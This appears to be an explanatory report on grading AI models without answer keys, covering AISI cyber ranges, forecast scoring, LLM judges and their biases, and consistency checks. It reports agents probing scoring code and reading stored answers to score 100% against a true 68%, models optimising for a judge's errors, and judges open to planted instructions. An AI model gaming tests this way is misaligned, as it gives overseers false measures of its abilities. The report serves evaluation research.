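Evaluators can score an agent, a model that takes actions on a computer over many steps, on what it achieves. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, tests hacking ability on cyber ranges, simulated networks where the agent has a goal such as finding a protected piece of data. The evaluator defines the goal so that a program can check whether the agent reached it, regardless of the steps it took.

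AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The agent has to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) for the research department's main administrator account. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both OpenAI models in the title succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that experts had spent five months building the range and that AISI had expected it to last for some time.

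GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 runs out of 12. A model with a true success rate of $p$ would do that with probability $p^{12}$, which falls below 5% when $p$ is less than about 0.78. So the model can very probably break into this network at least 75% of the time. But all 12 runs used the same network, so they count as only one test item for measuring how well the model breaks into hardened networks in general.

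The hash shows that the agent reached the goal, but not that it overcame every obstacle on the way. An error in the range's router let the models disguise their connections as internal ones and reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer machines. The network had automatic protection software but no security staff, so an attack that a person would have noticed counted as much as a stealthy one. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, because it wanted to measure what the models could do rather than what they would do for an ordinary user. These conditions limit what the success rate measures, but they don't undo the main finding, that the models found a way into a network where nobody had planted one.

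Agents that can act on a computer may also be able to reach the scoring system. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) documents a case where models tried to find out how the scoring code worked instead of doing the task. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes agents that passed 100% of a test by reading stored answers, although their true success rate was 68%.

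A careless scoring script can have the same effect without any cheating. In another of Wahi's cases, a program was rewriting a judge's instructions to bring the judge's ratings of code closer to human ones. When the program replaced the instructions with a meaningless placeholder, the judge stopped giving ratings, and the scoring script filled in a 3 out of 5 for each missing rating. Since 3 was close to the human average, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the placeholder won. Wahi recommends keeping answers out of agents' reach and adding a few cases that no honest agent can pass, so that a perfect score becomes a sign of cheating.

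### Forecasts

No agent can look up the answer to a question about next year's election, because it does not exist yet. The model gives a probability $p$, the evaluator waits, and the event either happens ($y=1$) or doesn't ($y=0$). A common way to score the forecast is the Brier score, $(p-y)^2$, where lower is better. If the event's true probability is $q$, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

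The second term does not depend on the forecast, and the first is smallest when $p=q$. A model therefore gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it actually estimated.

Someone has to word each question so that the outcome will settle it. "Will the prime minister resign by June 30?" needs a rule for a resignation announced in June that takes effect in August. The evaluator also needs many questions, because the better forecaster can score worse by chance. Suppose one model correctly assigns 70% to a set of events and another assigns 60%. The first model's expected Brier score is better by only 0.01, while the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.09. The evaluator would need about 320 independent questions for the expected gap to reach the usual 95% margin of error. Real questions are rarely independent, since one election can decide dozens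 of them.

Waiting to see whether a forecast comes true is awkward when developers replace their models every few months. Asking about past events avoids the wait, but the model may have seen the outcome in its training data or find it through a search. An evaluator can also check immediately whether a model's forecasts contradict one another, which can show that some are wrong but not that any are right.

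### Grading a solution by what it helps to solve

Many research problems have no checker of any of these kinds. They may still have easier relatives with known answers. Son and colleagues use these to grade a proposed solution to the hard problem, in a method that they call Consequence-Based Utility. A language model, the solver, receives the hard problem and one candidate solution, followed by a related question. If the candidate contains a sound method, the solver should do better on the related question than it would after reading a faulty one. The candidate's score is the solver's average accuracy:

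$$u = \frac{1}{KT}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{T} x_{kj}$$

Here $K$ is the number of related questions, $T$ is the number of times the solver attempts each one, and $x_{kj}$ is 1 if attempt $j$ at question $k$ is correct and 0 otherwise. The method does not require the answer to the hard problem.

One of their examples is a problem about an algebra built from a finite group of type $D_8$. The task is to square a certain sum in that algebra and add up the coefficients of the result. A correct candidate uses the fact that the sum is the algebra's identity element, the equivalent of the number 1, so squaring it changes nothing. The total is then the number of terms in the sum, which equals the number of "left cells" into which the group divides, 11,504. A wrong candidate also reduces the problem to counting the terms, but it treats left cells as irreducible representations, another set of objects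 attached to the group, and gives 170.

One related question, whose answer is known, asks for the same quantity for a group of type $E_7$. The correct candidate shows a solver which objects to count, but a solver that follows the wrong candidate may count representations again and get the answer wrong.

Son and colleagues tested the method on their ExpertMath problems. Each of the 70 main problems had an expert's solution and nine candidates written by models, four correct and five wrong. Four open-weight models served both as solvers and as ordinary judges, which read each candidate and rated it from 1 to 10. Each candidate received 64 attempts or 64 ratings, so the new method's better results did not come simply from using more computation.

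In the table, Acc@1 is the percentage of problems on which the top-ranked candidate was correct. A random choice among the nine model-written candidates would score 44%. AUC measures how reliably correct candidates scored above wrong ones, with partial credit for ties. A random ranking would score 50.

| Model | Acc@1 as judge | Acc@1 as solver | AUC as judge | AUC as solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
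| GPT-OSS-120B | 67.2 | 76.3 | 71.4 | 79.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 72.1 | 74.6 | 69.0 | 79.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 62.6 | 73.4 | 69.5 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 61.3 | 75.8 | 65.8 | 76.2 |

With 70 problems, an Acc@1 of 76.3 has a margin of error of about 10 points, so no single gain in that column is conclusive. All four models improved on both measures, which is more persuasive, although they were all tested on the same problems. The best model still put a wrong solution first on nearly a quarter of the problems.

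The largest gain was on the experts' own solutions. The expert's solution scored above the average wrong one only 48.6% of the time with GPT-OSS-120B as a judge, but 82.9% of the time with it as a solver. Son and colleagues suggest that judges favor long, conventionally formatted answers, whereas experts write tersely. On problems that the solver could hardly ever solve itself, the gap between correct and wrong solutions also shrank less with the solver than with judges, whose ratings became much less informative.

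The method measures whether a solution is useful, which is not quite the same as whether it is correct. A solution with the right approach and a slip in its last line might help as much as a perfect one, and a correct solution that relies on a special property of $D_8$ might not help at all. The method was strict in the tests. As a judge, Qwen3-235B gave above-average scores to 90% of the correct solutions written by models and 53% of the wrong ones. As a solver, it gave above-average scores to 52% of the correct solutions, and none of the four solvers gave them to more than 14% of the wrong ones.

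The related questions also have to be the right difficulty. If they are too easy, the solver answers them correctly regardless of what it has read, and if they are too hard, it always fails. On a set of easier, competition-level problems, GPT-OSS-20B did better as a judge, with an AUC of 69.1 against 64.0.

In the main experiment, experts wrote the related questions and supplied their answers. Son and colleagues concede that this can be nearly as difficult as solving the original problem, so much of the human work shifts to preparing these questions. They also tried related questions from earlier papers and from Gemini 3 Pro, keeping those that three models answered the same way. GPT-OSS-20B again did better as a solver than as a judge, with an AUC of 62.0 against 51.3 on one set and 69.8 against 48.8 on the other. These results are weaker evidence because a judge instead of an expert decided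 which candidates counted as correct. Son and colleagues have not tested the method on problems that nobody has solved, for which evaluators have so far relied on chains of judges.

### Work that nothing can check automatically

A test built only from checkable tasks measures performance only on such tasks. Suppose they make up a fifth of the work someone wants a model to do, and the model succeeds on 90% of them. If nothing is known about the other four-fifths, the model's success rate on all the work could be anywhere from 18% to 98%. Adding more checkable items to the test would not narrow that range.

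There is some reason to expect models to do worse on tasks without such checks. Developers also train models on problems with automatic checkers, since a checker can grade millions of attempts, and a model may improve most on the kinds of work it has practiced. The part of a task that can be checked may also not be the part that matters most. Lean can confirm a theorem that no mathematician would care about, and a patch that passes every test may be so convoluted that the next programmer has to rewrite it. Forecasting questions tend to cover events that a public record will settle within months, although a government may care more about a policy's effects over twenty years. And when an executive asks how to handle a personnel decision involving a German works council, no program can check the reply, so a person or another model has to judge it.

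## Language models as graders without an answer key

Given the question, a language model can grade the reply about the works council in seconds. Humanity's Last Exam already uses a language model as a judge, but that judge only has to decide whether a short answer matches the one in the answer key. Without a key, the judge has to work out whether the answer is right.

### What a judge reads and returns

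*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) lists the parts of a judge's input as the item to grade, the criteria, the type of comparison and, optionally, a reference answer. The judge outputs a score, a label or a ranking, often with an explanation.

In single-answer scoring, the judge gets one answer and marks it correct or incorrect, or rates it from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, it gets two answers and picks the better one. A typical pairwise prompt, printed in *TrustJudge* (2025), instructs the model to be impartial, to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to finish with A or B for the better answer, or C for a tie. Because accuracy is only one of these six qualities, a judge could follow the prompt and still prefer a wrong answer that is deeper and more detailed.

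A judge that compares two answers doesn't need a consistent scale on which a 7 always means the same thing. But a comparison can't show when both answers are wrong, so measuring a success rate requires single-answer scoring. Comparing every pair of ten models also takes 45 verdicts per question, while scoring each model's answer takes ten.

The criteria can be a single sentence or a long rubric, and a good rubric makes a large difference. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a test of long financial tasks, a judge's scores correlated with experts' grades at 0.204 without a rubric and 0.627 with one. Someone without financial expertise wrote the no-rubric prompt, so a better prompt might have narrowed the gap. Such a rubric also contains much of what an answer key would, because an expert has already decided what a good solution must include.

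Judges come fairly close to human graders when they have scoring rules, a reference analysis and supporting evidence. *VADE* (2026) gave a judge all three for finance and law questions, and the judge agreed with a human reviewer on 96.7% of individual scoring items. Agreement on whole answers was lower, at 81.7%, because an answer passes only if every item passes.

Without a reference answer, a judge may have to solve the question itself to grade a response. For *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had financial professionals write questions with full solutions. One concerns the 2023 expense for a company that leases telephones for two years from April 2023, paying $3,000 at the start and $9,000 at the end of each year. The payments total $21,000, or $10,500 a year, so the expense for nine months is $7,875. Given that solution, a judge mainly has to check for $7,875.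 Without it, the judge has to apply the accounting rule that spreads the cost evenly and then calculate the expense.

### The hope that checking is easier than answering

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. For example, people who could never solve a sudoku can still check a finished one. If grading were generally like this, a judge could grade answers it couldn't have produced, even those of a stronger model. The answer itself can also help the judge, since a derivation may contain a visible error.

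For other questions, the judge cannot detect an error from the answer alone. If an answer names the wrong author of an obscure short story, the judge has to know the right one or look it up.

*UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares how accurately models answer questions with how accurately they grade answers, using 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam that are not multiple choice. OpenAI's o3 answered 20% of them correctly, but when it graded other models' answers without the key, 65% of its verdicts were right. Accuracy at grading also rose faster than accuracy at answering from o3-mini to o4-mini to o3.

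These percentages make checking answers look easier than it is. Guessing almost never produces the right short answer, but random verdicts are right half the time. Models also answered most of these questions wrongly. In the study's main test, only 65 of the 500 answers were correct, so a judge that rejected every answer would have been right 87% of the time. The 65% figure therefore doesn't establish that o3 could tell good answers from bad ones.

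Precision and recall are more useful here. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts. A judge that rejects everything has a recall of zero.

### UQ's unsolved questions and its validators

Nie and colleagues wanted a judge that could help with questions nobody had answered. They started with about three million unanswered questions from 80 sites on Stack Exchange, a network where people post questions for others to answer. They then used simple rules to keep only questions that were at least two years old, had no answers at all, and had enough views and votes to suggest that people had tried to answer them. This left 33,916 questions, just over 1% of the original set.

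GPT-4o then attempted each remaining question, and a second model, o4-mini, assessed the question together with the attempt. A question survived if o4-mini rated it well defined, solvable in principle and objective in all three runs. Its estimates also had to be no higher than 40% for the chance that GPT-4o's answer was right and 70% for the chance that an expert could solve the question. This stage left 7,685 questions. It relied on grading without an answer key, which is the ability in doubt, so some easy questions may have survived because o4-mini misjudged a correct answer.

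People chose the final 500 questions. On the busiest sites, they mostly took the ones with the most votes. Two mathematics sites were the source of 308 questions, and another 35 came from a science fiction site, where users often try to identify a book from a half-remembered plot. Nie and colleagues concede that some questions may be unsolved only because nobody gave them much attention.

To grade the answers they built validators, chains of judge calls meant mainly to reject wrong answers. The standard one makes three kinds of check in order:

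1. *Cycle consistency.* The judge works backwards from the answer to the question it seems to address, and compares that with the real question. This catches answers that wander off the subject.
2. *Facts and logic.* The judge looks for false statements, arithmetic errors and gaps in the reasoning.
3. *Correctness.* The judge decides whether the answer as a whole is accurate and complete.

The validator makes each check three times, and the answer must pass all three to reach the next stage. Nie and colleagues also tried looser rules, such as a majority vote, and chains in which two different models both had to approve.

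The unsolved questions have no known answers to score these validators against, so Humanity's Last Exam served as the surrogate dataset. Five models answered 100 questions each, and the validators graded the answers without seeing the key. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages, and a few runs covered slightly fewer than 500 answers.

| Validator | Answers accepted | Of these, correct | Precision | Recall | Verdicts right |
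|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one plain question | 445 | 59 | 13.3% | 90.8% | 21.6% |
| o3, one plain question | 246 | 51 | 20.7% | 78.5% | 58.1% |
| o3, standard chain | 71 | 22 | 31.0% | 34.4% | 81.7% |
| o3, longer chain with five repeats | 61 | 16 | 26.2% | 25.4% | 81.5% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both chains must accept | 40 | 16 | 40.0% | 24.6% | 85.4% |
| Reject everything | 0 | 0 | – | 0% | 87.0% |

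In the first row, Claude accepted 89% of the answers, and these were barely more likely to be correct than the rest. The chains did far better, but adding more checks eventually stopped helping. The longer o3 chain rejected four more wrong answers than the standard one, but also six more correct ones.

The best validator has a precision of 40%, so 40 of every 100 answers it accepts are correct. To accept 100, it has to process about 1,250 answers, of which about 160 are correct, and it rejects around 120 of the correct ones. This can still be worthwhile for a team with little expert time. Experts who checked answers at random would have to read about 308 to find 40 correct ones, so reading only the 100 accepted answers saves them two-thirds of the work. The validator is a poor direct measure of how good the models are, because it accepted 8% of the answers when 13% were correct. The 40% figure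 is based on 40 accepted answers, so it has a margin of error of 15 points either way.

Errors in the answer key of Humanity's Last Exam add to the uncertainty. If the key is wrong for about one question in six, a few of the 24 answers counted as wrongly accepted may have been right.

Precision also depends on how many of the answers are correct to begin with. For a true success rate $a$, a validator that accepts a share $\alpha$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $\beta$ of correct ones has

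$$\text{precision} = \frac{a(1-\beta)}{a(1-\beta) + (1-a)\alpha}$$

The best validator accepted 5.5% of wrong answers and rejected 75% of correct ones. With those error rates, its precision would be 82% if half the answers were correct, but only about 8% if one in fifty were. Unsolved questions are likely to resemble the second case, so a validator's precision will fall on harder questions even if its error rates stay the same.

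### What happened on the unsolved questions

Nie and colleagues used the standard o3 chain to screen models' answers to the 500 unsolved questions. OpenAI's o3-pro did best, with 75 accepted answers (15%). Claude 3.7 Sonnet had six and GPT-4o none. Across all the models, 144 questions received at least one accepted answer.

Specialists and some of the people who had originally posted the questions were able to check the answers to 91 of these. They found a correct answer to 10, six of them in mathematics. That is 11%, about a third of the precision on Humanity's Last Exam. It probably understates the true figure, because an answer is easier to prove wrong than right, so wrong answers were more likely to be settled. The figure for all the questions, including the unchecked ones, would be 7% if none of the unchecked questions had a correct answer and 44% if all of them did.

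Models often cited references that do not exist. The validator could not look them up because it had no access to the web.

The error rates measured on the surrogate dataset, Humanity's Last Exam, apparently did not carry over to the unsolved questions. The o3 chain accepted 11% of wrong answers on the surrogate dataset. On the unsolved questions, it accepted between 1.2% and 8.8% of all answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3, so it must have accepted a smaller share of the wrong ones. Precision still fell because correct answers were so scarce. Correcting the scores with the error rates from Humanity's Last Exam would have produced nonsensical results, including negative success rates.

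A small check of whether the validator agrees with human reviewers can also mislead. They agreed on every verdict for 25 answers each from o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, but only because both rejected all 75. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the validator accepted three answers and the reviewers accepted one.

The validators' rankings of models were also unreliable. When Nie and colleagues ranked five models with six different validators on Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini and o3-mini each came first at least once. The strongest validator reproduced the true order, but someone without the answer key could not have known which of the six rankings to trust. Nie and colleagues advise against building leaderboards on such validators alone.

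On UQ's public leaderboard, the model with the most accepted answers is not the one with the most verified solutions. According to the project's *About Unsolved Questions*, GPT-5 has the most accepted answers, 88 out of 500, but no verified solutions, while o3-pro has 75 accepted and four verified. GPT-5 may have no verified solutions partly because too few people are available to check its answers.

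### Grading questions that the judge cannot answer

UQ's figures mix questions that the judge could have answered with others that it couldn't, but Krumdick and colleagues separated the two. They collected 1,200 answers from six models to 160 business and finance questions and 40 mathematics and reasoning questions. Three people marked each answer, and the researchers dropped the 14% that had no clear verdict. Five of the models then served as judges, so the researchers knew whether each judge had answered each question correctly itself.

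They measured agreement with the human verdicts by Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement, and $p_e$ is the rate expected if the judge and humans gave their verdicts independently. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The table gives results for pairs of answers, one correct and one wrong. The judge received either no reference answer, its own answer as the reference, or an expert's answer as the reference.

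| Judge | Its own answer to the question | No reference | Own answer | Expert's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | right | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi 4 | wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |

When given an expert's answer, GPT-4o graded the questions it had gotten wrong almost as well as the others. Its trouble grading them therefore came mainly from lacking the right answer, not from the questions being harder to grade. Telling a judge to solve the problem first is also risky, because GPT-4o's own solutions improved its grading only on questions it could solve and made it worse on the rest.

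GPT-4o and Llama kept some ability to pick the better answer to questions they had failed, so checking was slightly easier than answering. That advantage shrank when they had to grade one answer at a time, which is harder and more useful. When GPT-4o graded single answers to questions it had failed, its kappa was 0.16 (margin 0.14) without a reference answer and 0.81 with an expert's reference.

A model can write the reference answer, as long as the answer is correct. On questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges did nearly as well with its verified answers as with the experts' (a kappa of 0.61 against 0.69). When the references looked sound but contained a deliberate error, kappa fell to 0.21, well below the 0.46 the judges reached with no reference. Faulty references also occur in practice. In a widely used benchmark, 15 of the 40 mathematics and reasoning questions had faulty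 reference answers written by GPT-4.

The judges in this study are old, and a current model could answer most of the questions. Stronger judges can grade harder questions, but the problem remains because evaluators most need help with questions that the best models get wrong. The newer judges that Son and colleagues tested on research mathematics also struggled with problems that they could rarely solve themselves. Evaluators can correct a judge's average with some human labels, but *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that no such correction can save more than half the labels when the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades.

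### JudgeBench

A judge that agrees with people's preferences may still be bad at spotting errors, because people who grade quickly also favor the answer that looks better. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) built *JudgeBench* to test judges only on correctness. They had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times and kept the questions it got right only some of the time. Each of the 350 items pairs a right and a wrong answer to the same question. Both come from the same model, so the judge can't rely on differences in style.

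One question is about the capacity of a noisy communication channel. Both answers use the correct formula, but one treats the limit on output power as a limit on signal power and gets 0.79 bits instead of the correct 0.5. To choose between them, a judge has to notice which of the two powers the question limits.

Tan and colleagues reported that GPT-4o and other strong models of the time did only slightly better than random guessing. The test was especially hard for GPT-4o because it had made the errors itself, on questions it found difficult.

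*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent scores for eight small judges, nearly all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The best, RM-R1, scored 67.7%. It is a reward model (a model trained to score answers) that reasons in writing before giving a verdict. Four of the eight scored between 44.8% and 51.9%. The largest current models probably do much better, but many evaluators use small judges because they are cheap to run.

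### Position, length and self-preference

Judges also respond to features of an answer that have nothing to do with its quality. The best known is position: some judges tend to choose whichever answer comes first. The usual remedy is to run each comparison twice with the answers swapped. Krumdick and colleagues count a changed verdict as a tie, whereas Tan and colleagues count it as an error. Under the stricter rule, a judge that tossed a coin each time would score 25%. Swapping doubles the cost, and it exposes a biased verdict without revealing which answer is better. (Other checks of a judge's consistency work in a similar way.)

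Bias toward length and polish is harder to remove. The pairwise prompt in *TrustJudge* instructs the judge to ignore both order and length, but the judge may not comply. In the study by Son and colleagues, two reward models trained specifically for mathematics ranked wrong solutions above correct ones more often than not. Their AUC scores were 20.8 and 34.1, where a random ranking scores 50. The weaker model never scored an expert's solution above the average wrong one. Some of the experts' solutions were only concise sketches or pointers to published results, which may have lowered their scores.

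Self-preference is a judge's tendency to overrate its own answers. Nie and colleagues measured it through judge bias, the gap between the average score a judge gives a model and that model's true score. With simple prompts, Gemini overrated itself far more than it overrated other models, OpenAI's models overrated one another, and Claude overrated all the models. The o3 chain removed most of the bias. In Krumdick and colleagues' tests, judges wrongly accepted their own answers more often than other models' answers, and giving the judges an expert's reference answer reduced the difference.

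A model can approve its own wrong answers without any bias toward its own work. If it makes a mistake while answering, it is likely to make the same mistake while grading, and it will then approve any answer that contains the mistake, including other models' answers. Hiding which model wrote an answer would not prevent this, and neither would adding a second judge that shares the error.

Developers can train a judge on examples to make it less sensitive to order, length and style, but such judges become less accurate when they grade newer models. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges on answers from older, weaker models and had them grade answers from newer, stronger ones. Accuracy fell in all nine combinations of model and training method, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Retraining on the newer answers helped in every case. All the judges also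 did worse on questions that had not appeared in their training. An evaluator who applies a ready-made judge to next year's models should expect some loss of accuracy from both the newer answers and the unfamiliar questions.

The human verdicts used to test judges also have faults. Chehbouni and colleagues examined how researchers used one popular set of human ratings of summaries. The original raters scored fluency from 1 to 5 while looking at several summaries side by side. Later studies asked judges for scores from 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, or for a choice between two summaries, and one study didn't define fluency. A high correlation with such ratings is weak evidence that the judge measured what the people did.

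### Judges that gather evidence

A judge that only reads a response cannot detect an invented reference or a program that crashes. You et al. survey systems they call Agent-as-a-Judge, which run checks before reaching a verdict. Such a judge might run the code, search the web, open the files an agent claims to have changed, or break a solution into claims and verify them one by one. It then uses the results to choose its next check or give its verdict.

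There is a strong case for showing the judge the sources when the fact needed to assess an answer lies outside it. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an assistant that was asked the average cost of adding a second floor to a house and replied that its sources did not say. In three separate runs, a judge that saw only this careful reply found nothing wrong. When the judge also saw the sources, it pointed to the passage that gave a price per square foot.

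Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho tested three language models as judges of whether claims agreed with a source text. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of bad claims a judge flags and the share of good claims it doesn't flag. A judge that rejects every claim scores 50%. The judges scored 57% to 59% without the source and 78% to 80% with it. Without the source, the most expensive judge did far worse than the cheapest did with it, despite costing at least ten times as much.

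Extra material can also make a judge's grading worse. A plausible but wrong document raised the number of false alarms per sound answer from 12.4 to 20.9. When the judge was grading a news summary, adding a correct reference summary beside the article removed most of the benefit of the article, presumably because a good summary can differ from the reference in many ways. On questions with a single answer, a reference helped. A judge that searches for its own evidence therefore has to find the right passage, not just one on the same subject.

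You et al. compared scores and found "no uniform agentic advantage". TIR-Judge, a judge that writes and runs code, scored 83.7% on RM-Bench, a test with pairs of answers in chat, mathematics, programming and safety. The best judge without tools scored 73.9%. On JudgeBench, however, TIR-Judge scored one point lower than RM-R1, which has no tools, and the other four evidence-gathering judges did much worse.

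This comparison does not isolate the effect of tools, because TIR-Judge and the judges without tools were trained specifically for grading, while two of the weaker systems put an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model through a fixed series of checks. The benchmarks also consist of finished pairs of answers, many of which a judge can assess by reasoning alone, so looking things up does little to raise its score. Tools could help much more in judging agents' work, where a judge may need to check whether a file exists. Tools also bring new risks. You et al. warn that a judge may check the wrong claim or misread a tool's output, and that a web page it opens may contain instructions meant to manipulate it.

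### When models learn to please the judge

Everything so far assumes that the models being graded have not adapted to the judge. But developers also use judges' verdicts as rewards in training, and evaluators may use them to pick the best of several answers. Scores then rise because the answers improve or because they benefit more from the judge's mistakes.

Choosing the answer that a judge scores highest favors answers the judge overrates. Suppose a judge's score is the true quality of an answer plus an error, and the two are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. If someone draws 16 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will be about 2.5 points above average on average, but the true quality will be only about 1.25 points above, so half the apparent gain is error. The real share shrinks as the judge's errors grow. Training a model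 on the judge's scores can be worse than selection, because the model can learn to produce answers the judge overrates, instead of being limited to those that turn up by chance among 16. Beyond some point, quality may fall while the score keeps rising.

Kumar and colleagues found that a judge's feedback can lower quality even without training. A model's first attempts at following instructions met 84% of the specific constraints, which a program could check. After the model revised its work using feedback from a judge that could see the text but not the instructions, it met only 70%, and each further round of feedback made the results worse. A model told to revise without feedback reached 87%, and one given an exact list of the constraints it had missed reached 90%. A judge that saw the user's request without the constraints did nearly as much damage as one that saw none of the task, which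 is a more extreme condition.

An evaluator who used the same judge to measure progress could easily have missed this, because the judge could not detect which constraints the text broke. A score is therefore weak evidence of quality when it comes from a judge that helped train the model or select its answers. A different judge is better for the final measurement, but it will reward the same faults if it makes the same mistakes as the first.

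## Errors shown by a model's own inconsistency and uncertainty

An evaluator can sometimes catch mistakes without a judge by asking a model related questions and looking for contradictory answers. When two answers contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, even if the evaluator doesn't know which.

### What a contradiction proves

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.7 that an event will happen and, when asked separately, 0.5 that it won't. If the true probability of the event is $q$, the first estimate is too high by $0.7-q$ and the second by $0.5-(1-q)$. These errors add up to 0.2 whatever $q$ is, so at least one estimate is off by at least 0.1.

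Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, describe the general form of such a check. The evaluator picks two or more inputs with a known relation $P$ between them, and works out a relation $Q$ that must then hold between the correct answers. A model $f$ is consistent if, for all inputs,

$$\text{if } P(a, b) \text{ holds, then } Q(f(a), f(b)) \text{ holds too.}$$

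The evaluator changes an input, states how the output should change, if at all, and measures how far the actual outputs differ from that expectation. For example, rewording a question should not change the model's answer, and moving an event's deadline from 2030 to 2035 should not lower the probability the model assigns to it. Software engineers test programs in the same way and call it metamorphic testing.

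A model's contradictions put a minimum on its error rate. If a model contradicts itself on 20% of separate pairs of questions, at least 10% of its answers are wrong. They don't put a maximum on it, because consistent answers can also be wrong. A model with few contradictions can be less accurate than one with many, so passing a consistency check doesn't prove that a model is good at the task.

### Chess positions, forecasts and bail decisions

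Chess engines play far better than people, so nobody can reliably tell whether an engine has evaluated a position correctly. Fluri and colleagues tested one such engine, Leela Chess Zero, using rules a beginner could verify. Leela rates each position from −1 (loss) to 1 (win). The table shows how often two ratings that should have matched differed by more than a given amount.

| Change that should not affect the rating | Positions | Over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
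|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Play the move Leela recommends | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swap White's and Black's positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

The first row is not directly comparable with the others, because the researchers tried seven rotations or reflections of each board and recorded the largest difference. Large contradictions were rare but could decide a game. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, Leela's estimate fell to 0%, because the move gave White a chance to checkmate.

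Letting Leela search eight times as many positions before giving a rating reduced failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A program that repeatedly altered positions to make the contradictions larger found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling. The failure rate from such a search shows that the engine has flaws, but it doesn't estimate how often the engine errs in ordinary play.

Fluri and colleagues wrote or collected 380 forecasting questions and asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 a total of 1,220 variants. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong. The example of 0.7 and 0.5 scores exactly 0.2, so it would not count as strong.

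| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording leaves the forecast unchanged | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Forecasts for later years move only in the possible direction | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

A model fails the third check if, for example, it predicts a slower men's 100-meter world record in 2036 than in 2032. The last row looks worse partly because the researchers took the square root of the discrepancy for Bayes' rule, so a difference of just over 0.04 counted as a strong violation. Chance variation between runs explained less than a fifth of the strong violations in the rewording test.

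Legal experts may disagree about whether a suspect should get bail and still agree that a worse criminal record should not help. One study asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects and to ten altered versions of each, some with a better record and some with a worse one. In 78 cases (5%), the model denied the original suspect bail but granted it when the record was worse. This low rate is weak evidence that the decisions were good, since a model that always denied bail would never fail the check.

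Another test used a smaller model that predicts whether a case involves a human rights violation. Rewording a random fact rarely changed the model's prediction, but rewording the fact it weighted most heavily reversed half of its predictions of no violation.

### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

Consistency would be more useful if it predicted accuracy, because evaluators can measure consistency without waiting for events to happen. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) tested whether it does, using ten checks on questions whose outcomes were known to the researchers but came after the models' training data.

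They measured each violation by the profit that a trader could make from it. If a forecaster pays 70 cents for a bet that returns $1 if an event happens and 50 cents for the opposite bet, a trader can sell it both. Only one bet pays out, so the trader keeps 20 cents whatever happens. Paleka and colleagues used a market in which prices move as people trade, which gives a different profit. For probabilities $p$ and $p'$ of an event and its negation, the guaranteed profit is

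$$V = -2\ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-p')} + \sqrt{(1-p)p'}\right)$$

Probabilities of 0.7 and 0.5 give a violation of about 0.043. The researchers counted a check as failed if the violation was at least 0.01, which is roughly the value for 0.5 and 0.6. The measure is stricter near certainty. For example, 0.89 and 0.01 miss a total of 1 by 0.1, just as 0.5 and 0.6 do, but their violation is about 0.057.

The next table shows how strongly the average violation correlated with the Brier score (higher means worse forecasts) on two sets of questions. One set came from forecasting websites, and a language model wrote the other from news articles.

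| Check | Forecasting websites | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability: $P(A)\,P(B \mid A) = P(A \text{ and } B)$ | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Rewording | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
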